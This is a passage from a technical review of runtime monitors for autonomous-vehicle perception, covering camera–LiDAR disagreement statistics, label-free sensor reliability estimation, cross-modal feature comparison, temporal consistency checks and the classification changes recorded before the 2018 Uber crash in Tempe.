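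The labels may also inflate the number of joint misses. *Far3Det* (Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues, 2022) counted 187,528 labelled objects in the validation set, of which 29,275 contained no laser point in the current frame. Standard nuScenes scoring excludes such objects, but Cao and colleagues probably included many of them, because they used almost exactly the same total number of objects. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about a third of the objects without laser points were in plain view. The rest were hidden behind other objects, and annotators had filled in their positions from earlier and later frames.

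A detector can hardly be expected to find an object that was completely hidden. Such objects make up about 10 per cent of all the labels. If neither detector found any of them, removing them lowers the rate of joint misses to 23.4 per cent and the rate expected under independence to 15.9 per cent. The excess shrinks by only about a quarter.

### How far these rates apply elsewhere

Cao and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on about 19,000 objects from KITTI, whose LiDAR has 64 beams instead of 32, and about 191,000 from Waymo's public dataset. Only the camera found 11.2 per cent of pedestrians and 3.8 per cent of cars on KITTI, and 14.8 and 5.1 per cent on Waymo. The difference between small and large objects therefore seems to hold across datasets. They did not repeat the breakdown by distance, so there is no similar check on how often both sensors missed the same object at each range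 of distances.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the detectors and the counting method. In Cao and colleagues' table, TransFusion-L finds 49 per cent of pedestrians, while Kuznietsov and colleagues report 85 per cent for the same detector on the same validation set. The latter group accepted any pedestrian detection centred within 2 metres of the real person and used a lower confidence threshold, 0.14. Under Cao and colleagues' overlap rule, a sideways error of 38 centimetres is enough to rule out a match for a pedestrian whose box is 70 centimetres square. Some of the "missed" pedestrians in the table were therefore probably detected, but slightly out of place or with low confidence. Developers of a monitor would have to measure its normal disagreement rate with their own detectors and matching rule.

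The rates also come from mild weather. Kuznietsov and colleagues checked records from the nearest weather stations and found that visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres and rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour. Cao and colleagues left out weather and lighting because the datasets record them for whole scenes, not individual objects. Fog would increase disagreement if it affected only the camera, but it might reduce disagreement if it affected both sensors, because more objects would end up in the "neither" column.

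Finally, the study measures only recall. It starts from real objects, so it does not count detections of nonexistent objects, which a monitor would also register as disagreements.

### Judging a disagreement against what is normal

A monitor can raise fewer flags by taking into account how unusual a disagreement is for that kind of object in that position. Cao and colleagues extracted rules from their data that roughly indicate what is normal. When a cone or pedestrian has fewer than five laser points on it, only the camera finds it in 54 to 67 per cent of cases. When a car is within 30 metres and has at least 50 laser points, both detectors find it in 89 per cent of cases. It is therefore routine for only the camera to find a pedestrian with three laser points, but the same disagreement over a car at 20 metres with 80 points deserves attention.

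Being far away and sparsely covered by laser points affects detection more than the two effects added together, so a limit on distance alone would not work as well. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which of the four columns an object belongs in from its distance, direction, number of laser points, visibility, class and size. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81 for objects that neither detector found but only 0.45 for those that only the camera found. Camera-only objects are the ones that reveal the LiDAR detector's misses, so a monitor would have the least reliable estimate of what is normal for the disagreements that matter most.

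Cao and colleagues also produced a simpler reliability map, which estimates each sensor's recall for every cell of the bird's-eye-view map. It uses only distance, direction and the local density of laser points, so it is available before any object has been detected. They tested it by using it to adjust how four existing fusion detectors weight camera and LiDAR features. Mean average precision rose by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. The gain of 0.1 for GAFusion was not statistically significant. They think the map helped less with detectors that already adapt their weights.

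The gains are small, but the map seems to contain real information. Extra training without it improved BEVFusion by only 0.3 points, and a map filled with random values made BEVFusion slightly worse. A map based on position alone added 0.2 points, and including the density of laser points raised the gain to 0.6.

Cao and colleagues did not test the map as a monitor. It gives two separate recalls, which are not enough to calculate the expected disagreement because the detectors tend to succeed and fail together. Between 30 and 50 metres, the detectors disagree about 34.6 per cent of objects. Their recalls at that range are 37.9 and 57.1 per cent, which would imply disagreement about 52 per cent of objects if the detectors were independent. A monitor calibrated to 52 per cent would miss a large increase in disagreement. It would be better to estimate the disagreement rate directly from labelled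 drives.

Dirt on part of the LiDAR can also make the density of laser points misleading, because fewer points return from every object behind the dirt. A monitor that treats missed detections as normal when an object has few points would then overlook the fault. To avoid this, the monitor could compare the number of points with the number a clean sensor should receive from an unobstructed object of the same size at the same distance.

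### Estimating error rates without labels

All these rates come from labelled data, which is expensive to produce. A fleet of cars records far more driving than anyone could label, so it would be useful to estimate each sensor's error rate using only the pattern of agreement between sensors.

Cao and colleagues' table shows how this can go wrong. Suppose nobody had labelled the objects and neither detector ever reported a false one. The "neither" column would be unknown. If the detectors were independent, the LiDAR detector's recall would be the same for objects the camera had found as for all other objects. The camera found 46.4 per cent of the objects and both detectors found 37.8 per cent, so the LiDAR detector's estimated recall would be 81 per cent, but its actual recall was 60 per cent.

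The estimate of joint misses is even further off. For two detectors,

neither = k × (camera only × LiDAR only) / both

where k measures how strongly their results are linked and equals 1 if they are independent. With k = 1, the formula gives 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or 5.1 per cent of the labelled objects. The true figure is 31.2 per cent, which corresponds to a k of about 6. Without labels, there is no way to tell which k is right, because every value fits the three visible columns equally well. Borrowing k from an earlier labelled drive is risky too, since it ranges from 2.6 within 10 metres to almost 16 beyond 50 metres.

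More sensors make the problem easier. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, describe a method that also allows for false detections. It records which sensors report an object at each moment in an area they all cover. It then estimates the probability that the area contains an object and, for each sensor, the probabilities of a correct detection and of a false one, by finding the values that best explain how often each combination of reports occurs.

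Two sensors leave five unknown values, but the frequencies of the four possible combinations of reports provide only three independent numbers. Three sensors provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are independent but leaves no extra data to check that assumption. Five sensors provide 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, so the model can also estimate some forms of dependence. Even then, an object that all five sensors miss produces the same reports as an empty road.

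Berk and colleagues say that the method finds the correct error rates as long as its model of dependence is adequate. They later treated the question at length in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019). Tests on real data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with labels based on a high-resolution LiDAR and human annotation. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues applied the approach to Waymo data. They could get close to the true rates, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. This is a serious weakness because, without labels, an engineer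 would not know which parameters to trust.

Assumptions about how dependent the sensors' errors are also greatly affect how much testing a car needs. Berk and colleagues consider a hypothetical limit of one safety-critical perception error per billion hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about two billion hours of driving without a failure. They then assume the car has three sensors and accepts an object when at least two report it. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor can make about 1.5 errors per thousand hours and the car will still meet the limit. Demonstrating that sensor error rate takes on the order of a thousand hours.

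In their model, the probability that two particular sensors make an error at the same time is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each sensor's error probability and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When errors are very rare, p² is tiny, so even a small ρ dominates. If ρ is 0.01, meaning that an error in one sensor coincides with an error in another about one time in a hundred, the model allows each sensor only about one error per 30 million hours. That is still easier than one per billion, but no ordinary test programme could demonstrate it.

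Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between sensors that work on different physical principles, and call for more research on it. In Cao and colleagues' table, the correlation between camera and LiDAR misses is about 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.40 overall. These figures include brief and harmless misses, so they can't be used directly as ρ for safety-critical errors, but they make it hard to assume that ρ is near zero.

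Engineers could try to make the errors less dependent on each other. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes preliminary experiments in which special training reduced the average correlation between several networks' errors to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

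## Comparing sensors through their learned features

A monitor that compares two lists of detections misses any conflict that stays below the detectors' confidence thresholds. Suppose the camera network gives a half-hidden pedestrian a confidence of 0.25, the LiDAR network gives the same spot 0.02, and both detectors discard everything below 0.3. Neither list contains the pedestrian, so the lists agree. The networks' internal features may still differ at that spot, so a monitor that compares features can register the conflict before either detector reports an object. It can also detect problems that don't involve an object, such as a LiDAR that has shifted on its mount while the road ahead is empty.

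### Why raw features cannot be subtracted

A feature vector is the list of numbers a network computes for one place in the image or on the bird's-eye-view map. Training determines what each number represents, so the same position in the list represents different things in two networks trained separately. The 17th number might respond to vertical edges in the camera network and to flat surfaces in the LiDAR network, so the difference between them is meaningless. The order of the numbers is also arbitrary. If an engineer shuffled the numbers in one layer and rearranged the next layer's weights to match, the detections would stay the same, but the differences from the other network's features would change. A shared bird's-eye-view map doesn't solve this, because it aligns the features' positions but not their meanings.

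Differences in scale are another obstacle to comparing sensors, even when their outputs are supposed to be comparable. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a driving system that estimates the reliability of its camera and LiDAR separately. Under matched corruption, the LiDAR's reliability estimate varied over a wider range than the camera's, partly because the two networks were trained with different loss functions.

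Engineers can make features comparable in three ways. They can train both networks to place features in a common space, known as a shared embedding, where camera and LiDAR data from the same place end up close together. They can also leave the networks unchanged, train a small extra network to predict one modality's features from the other's, and use the prediction error to measure the conflict. Or they can give each modality its own classifier, called a head, and compare the class probabilities, which mean the same thing for every sensor.

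### Measuring the difference

For two feature vectors a and b, the cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine distance between two feature vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The normalised Euclidean distance scales both vectors to length 1 and measures the straight line between their ends. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and the normalised Euclidean distance is √(2 × 0.04), or about 0.28. The two measures always rank pairs in the same order. Both ignore the length of the vectors, so neither detects a fault that weakens all of a sensor's features by the same factor.

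Class probabilities need a different measure. Suppose the two heads classify the same object as follows.

| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera head** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **LiDAR head** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, which gives 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. The Hellinger distance between probabilities p and q is

√(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

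and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.39. Because of the square roots, it is more sensitive to small probabilities. A class that one head puts at 0 and the other at 0.1 adds about 22 times as much to the sum as a class with 0.5 and 0.6, while the L1 distance treats the two cases alike.

Both distances are zero if each head gives every class a probability of one third. A monitor that uses only the distance can't distinguish two sensors that agree from two that are equally unsure.

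### A shared embedding for camera and LiDAR

In *Cross-modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring* (2021), Chen, Liu and Pei built a shared embedding that is sensitive to misalignment. Their software projects the laser points into the camera image to produce a sparse depth picture. One small network processes the photograph and another processes the depth picture, each outputting a feature vector for every position. The monitor's score is the average distance between the two vectors over the positions where a laser point landed.

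The networks trained on matched and mismatched pairs to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a matched pair, the loss grows with the distance between the vectors. For a mismatched pair at distance d, the loss is (m − d)² if d is below a set margin m, and zero otherwise. With a margin of 1, a mismatched pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.36 to the loss, while one at distance 1.2 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes mismatched pairs apart only until the distance between them reaches the margin.

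Real sensor faults are too rare to collect in large numbers, so Chen and colleagues generated mismatches from intact KITTI recordings, without human labels. They paired a laser scan with an image from 2 to 10 frames away or from a random scene, changed the calibration by up to 5 degrees and half a metre, or displaced the features by 2 to 20 positions. Late in training they dropped the random scenes, which were too easy, and made the remaining mismatches smaller.

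The monitor was tested on recordings from three drives. Half the samples were intact, and the rest had a random fault: lost synchronisation, wrong calibration, image blur, extra laser points or displaced laser points. The last three were absent from the training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the monitor's precision over all levels of recall, was 98.1 out of 100. Guessing would score about 50.

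Three variants did worse. One that computed a single distance for the whole image scored 87.1, and one that also compared positions without a laser point scored 93.9. Using deeper layers of the networks reduced the score to 86.8. Deeper layers represent what is in a scene but lose detail about where it is, and a small misalignment changes only the position.

The 98.1 would be lower on the road, because precision falls when faults are rare and few cars have a faulty sensor half the time. Some of the faults were also large. KITTI has ten frames per second, so the smallest time shift on the researchers' severity scale, two frames, is 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, and much smaller timing errors can matter.

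Chen and colleagues also examined whether the distance indicates how much a fault harms detection. They added increasing amounts of noise to the laser points and measured how far the accuracy of PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector, fell. The linear correlation between the distance and this fall was 0.843, and the rank correlation was 0.920. Two standard measures, which compare the noisy laser points directly with the clean ones, reached at most 0.536 and 0.620. They took at least 16 seconds per sample, compared with 3 milliseconds for the embedding. They also require a clean scan, which a car would not have.

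The researchers measured the distance on one part of KITTI and the fall in accuracy on another, then linked the two through the noise level. The correlations therefore show that more noise tends to increase both, but not that a high distance in a particular frame means the detector has missed something there. A pedestrian whom the LiDAR detector fails to recognise can still have laser points that line up perfectly with her image.

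The embedding also can't identify the faulty sensor, because blur, laser noise and bad calibration all increase the average distance. Chen and colleagues suggest ruling out camera faults with an image-quality check and misalignment with a calibration check, which would leave the LiDAR as the likely cause. The monitor could locate a conflict within the scene, however. When the team blacked out part of an image, the distance rose in that region.

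Later work has mostly made the method more specialised. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) describes a monitor that detects only calibration errors. Its compact networks can run in real time. In the first stage of training, the camera and LiDAR networks learn to separate matched from mismatched pixels. In the second, their features serve as input for detecting miscalibration.

In its sensitivity analysis, *FlowCalib* created the same misalignment between camera and LiDAR in two ways, by rotating the LiDAR or by rotating the camera in the opposite direction. Fused detectors lost accuracy mainly when the LiDAR was rotated, because they rely on it to locate objects. The relative error between the sensors is identical in both cases, so a distance between their features can't distinguish the harmful misalignment from the nearly harmless one.

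Zhou and colleagues propose comparing camera and radar by estimating from each which cells of the bird's-eye-view map are occupied. This avoids the problem of incompatible features, since "occupied" means the same thing for both sensors, but they have not tested the comparison.

### Predicting one sensor's features from the other's

Factory inspection is a good place to test feature prediction because the conditions are controlled. In *Cross-Modal Mapping and Dual-Branch Reconstruction for 2D–3D Multimodal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026), Daci, Renó and colleagues look for defects in ten kinds of product, including bagels, cable glands and tyres. The dataset, MVTec 3D-AD, has 2,656 defect-free samples for training and 1,197 for testing. Each sample pairs a colour photograph with a 3D scan whose measured points correspond to pixels in the photograph, so there is almost no calibration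 error to distort the comparison.

Two large, frozen pretrained networks compute features for the photograph and the scan. For each product, one small network learns to predict the scan's features from the photograph's at the same pixel, and another learns the reverse. Both train only on defect-free samples and minimise the cosine distance between predicted and actual features. On a new sample, the system computes the normalised Euclidean distance between predicted and actual features in both directions and multiplies the two results. It ignores pixels without a 3D measurement.

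Multiplying the two distances gives a pixel a high score only if both predictions fail. Distances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.16. This probably helps prevent false alarms from harmless variation that can't be predicted from the other modality. For example, a peach's shape is a poor guide to where its skin is red, so predicting the photograph from the scan will often go wrong even when the peach is good.

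The full system also has two networks that each reconstruct one modality's features from that same modality, to catch defects that look unusual in only one modality. For telling defective samples from sound ones, cross-modal prediction had an AUROC of 0.954, reconstruction 0.950, and the two together 0.973. Cross-modal prediction was better than reconstruction at locating defects, scoring 46.0 out of 100 against 41.0 on a strict measure that allows very few false alarms among normal pixels. The combination scored 46.5.

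Adding a second modality didn't help with every product. For cable glands, the AUROC was 0.636 with photographs, 0.899 with scans and 0.930 with both. For potatoes, it fell from 0.952 with photographs alone to 0.931 with both. Daci and colleagues found that false alarms came mainly from normal regions unlike anything in the training samples, and that the system tended to miss very small or faint defects.

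Normal variation is far greater on a street than among the products in these tests. Each pair of prediction networks had to learn how appearance relates to shape for only one product, such as a bagel, whereas a car's networks would have to learn this for every vehicle, building and plant it passes. The method also needs closely aligned data, which a moving car can't always provide, and it processed only 2.7 samples per second on a data-centre processor. Still, it seems well suited to detecting some sensor conflicts on the road. If a car encountered a poster of another car, like the one that made the Volkswagen ID.3 stop in the test by Aslam and colleagues, the network would predict a car's shape from the camera's features while the LiDAR measured a flat surface.

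### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Research on class probabilities has focused on whether disagreement between modalities reveals inputs from classes that did not occur in training. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 85,000 video clips of human actions. Its modalities are video, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Each modality has its own classification head, and a fused head combines their features.

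On HMDB51, they found that the video and flow heads gave similar probabilities for familiar actions but often favoured different classes for unfamiliar ones. The average L1 distance between the two heads' probabilities was 0.63 for familiar clips and 1.42 for unfamiliar clips. They attribute this to the network having learned nothing about the meaning of an unfamiliar action, so each head's prediction is a guess based on its own modality's cues.

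They then trained networks to widen this gap with a method called Agree-to-Disagree. For every training clip, the loss pushes both heads towards the correct class but favours differences in how they spread the remaining probability. Suppose the correct class is "run" and both heads give it 0.8. If the video head gives "jump" 0.15 and "climb" 0.05, while the flow head gives them 0.05 and 0.15, the Hellinger distance over those two classes is 0.16, and training tries to increase it. A second technique creates artificial unfamiliar examples by mixing the features of neighbouring classes, and trains the heads to disagree on those too.

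Both this study and a later reply to it report the share of unfamiliar clips that a monitor misses when its threshold wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar clips. A random score would miss 95 per cent. With a standard novelty score, the two techniques together reduced misses from 43.4 to 36.4 per cent on HMDB51 and from 68.8 to 63.7 per cent on the larger Kinetics-600. Dong and colleagues used disagreement in training but not as the alarm, since the novelty score uses only the fused head's output.

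Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, tested it as an alarm and found it weak, even in networks that had trained with Agree-to-Disagree. They got better results from the relation between the single-modality heads and the fused head. For familiar clips, a simple formula predicts the fused head's raw score for each class:

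fused score ≈ w₀ + w₁ × video score + w₂ × flow score

The weights come from familiar clips that the network did not train on. On HMDB51, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.998. The formula fits less well for an unfamiliar clip, so the monitor converts the predicted and actual scores to probabilities and uses the distance between them as its alarm score. Compared with disagreement alone, this score reduced the share of missed clips by 9.9 percentage points when the unfamiliar actions came from Kinetics-600 itself, and by 16.0 points when they came from HMDB51.

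The two studies are compatible. Individual clips can overlap heavily despite an average gap between 0.63 and 1.42, and a weak modality will often disagree with a strong one about familiar clips too. The formula probably does better because its weights account for how much each modality normally contributes to the fused result.

The new score is still not a strong alarm by itself. Doorenbos and colleagues combine it with a check for unusual features and with the fused head's confidence. They report each part's contribution for a network trained on Kinetics-600 and tested on unfamiliar actions from either the same dataset or HAC, which shows humans, animals and cartoon figures.

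| Unfamiliar clips missed (%) | Same dataset | HAC |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation between heads** | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| **Unusual features and fused confidence** | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| **All three** | 64.0 | 41.6 |

Adding the relation between heads to the other two parts improved results by only 0.8 points on one test and 0.1 on another. In the main experiments, results on the first test varied by about 1.1 points between training runs, so neither gain is clearly more than noise. The complete detector beat the best earlier method by an average of 6.2 points across four unfamiliar datasets, but much of that advantage may come from its check for unusual features.

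The method would at least be easy to add to an existing system. Many fused networks have no single-modality heads, but when Doorenbos and colleagues added them to a trained network and fine-tuned it for one more pass through the data, misses rose by less than half a point.

Neither study tests disagreement as an alarm on driving data. The reply's only test outside action recognition uses colour and depth images of objects. Dong and colleagues run one experiment on camera and LiDAR data from SemanticKITTI. The network assigns a class to every laser point, and all vehicles count as unfamiliar. Agree-to-Disagree training reduced the share of missed vehicle points from 53.4 per cent with ordinary late fusion to 49.0 per cent, but this again measures the effect of the training. The vehicles also appeared unlabelled in the training scenes, so they were less unfamiliar than an object the network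 had never encountered. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) applies the same procedure to nuScenes as well.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to cars. Optical flow is calculated from the video, so a dirty lens would affect both modalities, whereas a camera and a LiDAR are separate devices. Both studies also measure whether an input is unfamiliar, which, as Ferreira and colleagues argue, is a different question from whether the output is wrong.

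### How training for agreement can hide a conflict

Fusion works better when the modalities' features are compatible, so developers often train the networks to produce similar features. This can remove differences that a monitor needs. For example, a camera's features may encode that a traffic light is red, but a LiDAR can't measure colour. If the networks are trained only for agreement, the camera network can lower the loss by discarding the colour. In the extreme case, both networks output the same constant vector for every scene, so the distance between their features is always zero, whatever happens to the sensors.

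Training on mismatched pairs, like those that Chen and colleagues generated, prevents the networks from mapping every input to the same vector, because that would give each mismatched pair the maximum loss. It doesn't guarantee that the features keep every useful difference, since the networks only have to detect the kinds of mismatch that occur in training.

In their survey *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the problem can persist even with such pairs when one network is much more powerful than the other. Training may then push the weaker modality towards a trivial match and suppress the cues that would reveal an anomaly. They add that aligning whole scenes can smooth out local detail, which hides conflicts that affect only a small part of the input. A conflict over a distant pedestrian could be lost this way.

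Dong and colleagues' experiments on HMDB51 give some support to this concern. The researchers added different training objectives to the same basic network and measured how many unfamiliar clips the standard novelty score missed.

| Added training objective | Unfamiliar clips missed (%) |
|---|---|
| **None** | 43.4 |
| **Equalise the size of the modalities' features** | 55.6 |
| **Make one modality imitate the other** | 53.8 |
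| **Pull matching examples together and push others apart** | 39.7 |
| **Agree-to-Disagree with artificial examples** | 36.4 |

The two objectives that only bring the modalities closer made detection worse with this score and with all three of the other novelty scores the researchers tried. The objective that also pushes examples apart improved detection with this score and made little difference with one of the others. The researchers didn't measure disagreement between the modalities directly, so they can't confirm that losing it made detection worse.

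Training for robustness can have a similar effect. If a camera network learns to ignore changes in colour, a colour fault barely alters its features. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* names this as a weakness of its reliability estimates and suggests a separate check on the raw input. The lack of a warning is harmless if the detector is unaffected, but other software in the car, such as the part that reads traffic lights, may depend on colour.

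As one remedy, Mou and colleagues describe freezing the stronger network and adapting only the weaker one, with an additional task that forces it to preserve its own information. Daci and colleagues freeze both networks and train only the small networks that predict one's features from the other's, so training never pushes the features to agree. In a car, the monitor would then need its own networks, which would take extra computation. It would also compare different features from those the fused detector uses, so it could miss an error that arises inside the detector.

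## Unstable detections and tracks over time

A check over time needs only one sensor because it compares the system's current output with its recent output, whereas comparing sensors requires at least two that can observe the same spot.

### Predicting the next frame

Like a tracker, the monitor uses an object's last known state to predict its state in the next frame, corrects for the vehicle's own motion and compares the result with the new detection. The comparison depends on the kind of instability.

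| Instability | Test |
|---|---|
| **An object vanishes and returns** | Count the frames in which the object should be visible but no detection lies near its predicted position |
| **The class switches** | Compare the new class with the track's most common recent class |
| **The box jumps** | Measure the distance between the predicted and detected positions |
| **The speed is impossible** | Compare the implied speed and acceleration with limits for that class of object |
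| **The confidence swings** | Compare the score with its recent average, which should normally rise as the car gets closer |

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h behind a cyclist who rides at 5 metres per second in the same direction. In one frame the cyclist is 30.0 metres ahead. In the 0.1 seconds before the next frame, the car covers 1.39 metres and the cyclist 0.50 metres, so the cyclist should now be 29.1 metres ahead. The detector reports 30.6 metres instead. For that to be right, the cyclist would have had to cover 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, or 20 metres per second. Reaching that speed from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds takes an acceleration of 150 metres per second squared, about 15 times gravity.

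Without the correction for the car's own motion, the software would have predicted the cyclist at 30.5 metres, and the jump would have looked like an error of 10 centimetres.

A limit on acceleration alone would cause constant false alarms, because small measurement errors also imply impossible accelerations. If each position has an independent error with a spread of 10 centimetres, an acceleration calculated from three successive frames at this rate has a spread of about 24 metres per second squared. Using positions one second apart reduces the spread to 0.24, but the test then takes two seconds. It is better to divide the jump by its expected spread, as in the chi-square test for two sensors. If the prediction and detection have a combined spread of 0.3 metres, as they might with LiDAR, a jump of 1.5 metres is five times the spread and should be flagged. If the spread is 2 metres, which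 is plausible for a camera's depth estimate, the same jump is within the expected error.

### Changes that are not errors

Even if perception is working, detections vanish when objects pass behind a van and appear when objects enter from a side street. Changes in the scene can also produce other patterns in the table. For example, a cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle has arguably changed class, and confidence in a stop sign falls when a pedestrian covers part of it.

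A monitor can identify many of these changes as normal with a visibility check like the one Geissler and colleagues use for missing detections. The same check can cover new objects, which normally appear at the edge of the view or beside something that could have hidden them. An object that first appears on open road 15 metres ahead is suspect, because the sensor had a clear view of that spot in the previous frame. The check fails if the detector has missed a van that hides a pedestrian, because the monitor then wrongly classes her as visible.

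### How a tracker can hide instability

Trackers smooth their output so that the planner does not react to every small error. Suppose a tracker moves its estimate one fifth of the way from the predicted position to each new detection. The cyclist's jump of 1.5 metres then reaches the planner as a shift of 0.3 metres. Trackers also bridge missed frames, so a pedestrian detected only in every second frame still has an unbroken track.

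The tracker may also leave the detection unmatched to the old track. If its matching limit is 1 metre, the cyclist's new position starts a second track, while the first continues by prediction until it expires. Each track moves smoothly, so a test that examines them one at a time detects no problem. A monitor therefore needs the unsmoothed detections, or the residuals the tracker calculates when matching them. It should also check whether a new track has started near one that is ending.

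A smooth track can follow the wrong object. Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation*, studied software that follows a chosen object through general video. When the object leaves the picture, the tracker SAM 3 can switch to a look-alike and still report high confidence. Isolated odd measurements also occur during correct tracking, so the researchers' monitor accumulates evidence over several frames. It detected 86 per cent of persistent failures on the video dataset SA-V.

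### Writing the checks as rules

Developers can write many of these tests as short programs, which Kang, Raghavan and colleagues call model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). Their flicker check flags an object that appears, disappears and reappears within a set time, but allows a single appearance or disappearance. It took 60 lines of code, including shared functions. They also wrote checks for objects that appear too briefly and for three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. Another check projects LiDAR boxes into the camera image and counts those without a matching camera box.

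The group ran the camera–LiDAR check on nuScenes and the two temporal checks on night-time video from a fixed street camera. They then inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each check by hand.

| Check | Alarms where a detector was wrong, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| **Flicker** | 48 |
| **Brief appearance** | 44 |
| **Three overlapping vehicles** | 50 |
| **Camera–LiDAR disagreement** | 49 |

The other two flicker alarms and six brief-appearance alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames. Some errors the checks caught in the street video had higher confidence than 94 per cent of all boxes, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would have missed them.

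These figures measure only precision. Kang and colleagues did not measure how many errors the checks missed or how often they would interrupt an ordinary drive. The camera detector was also weak, with a mean average precision of 34.4 out of 100 on the street video and 10.6 on nuScenes, so there were many errors to find. With a better detector, changes that were not errors would probably make up a larger share of the alarms. The figure of 49 out of 50 for camera–LiDAR disagreement is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts an error by either detector, even if fusion would have corrected it.

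Kang and colleagues did not run the flicker check on nuScenes because they thought its two labelled frames per second were too few. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between frames at that rate. The street video came from a fixed camera, so the results are weak evidence about flicker seen from a moving car, where objects constantly pass behind one another.

Temporal logic is a formal notation for rules of this kind. It adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic, and software can turn a formula into a monitor that updates with every frame. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, state a mathematical condition for a car approaching a stop sign that translates into a readable rule:

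*Always, if the sign is farther away than the car's stopping distance and confidence in it is at least 0.75, confidence must stay at 0.75 or above until the car reaches the sign.*

The monitor only has to store whether the first half of the rule has been met. Once it has been met, any frame with a confidence below 0.75 is a violation.

### Confidence swings in rain and darkness

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured confidence as the average score of five camera detectors. They ran 972 simulated approaches to a stop sign and then 1,056 harsher ones, all at 48 km/h with a stopping distance of about 25.6 metres. They also made two real drives in which a person partly hid the sign. The rule gives mixed results when applied to four of the approaches they describe.

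| Approach | Confidence as the car got closer | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Real drive at 16 km/h** | Above 0.75 at 28 m, 0.15 at about 10 m, above 0.75 again at about 7 m | Yes |
| **Simulated rain at night, sign partly behind an ambulance** | 0.68 at 16.6 m, 0.55 at 13.6 m, 0.75 at about 12.6 m | No |
| **Simulated heavy rain and fog, sign partly behind a tree** | 0.70 at 25.6 m, above 0.75 at 19.6 m, then unstable until about 8 m | No |
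| **Simulated clear day, sign with altered colours and texture** | 0.65 at 34.6 m, 0.15 at 31.6 m, 0.70 at 22.6 m, 0.42 at 16.6 m | No |

In the real drive, the stopping distance was only 6 metres, so the car still had room to stop when confidence in the sign collapsed. The person in front of the sign may have been covering more of it by then. Even so, a planner that had started to brake for the sign could have stopped braking.

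The three simulated swings don't break the rule because confidence never reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. A second rule could require confidence to reach that level in time, but a monitor can apply it only if another source, such as a map, shows that there is a sign. A limit on how fast confidence may fall would be more direct. With the altered sign, confidence fell by 0.5 over 3 metres, in less than a quarter of a second.

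Fog and a low sun, which made the simulated scenes dark, affected the detectors most. Vassilev and colleagues describe selected approaches to a sign in detail but don't count how many had swings in confidence, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a rule based on such swings would fire. In the second real drive, at 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance. Their confidence stayed steady near zero, so no test for instability would have flagged the miss.

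### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator behind the wheel, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a reconstruction by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator (report HAR-19/03, 2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing its classification of her.

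| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| **5.2** | Other (LiDAR, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stationary |
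| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| **1.5** | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to follow the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

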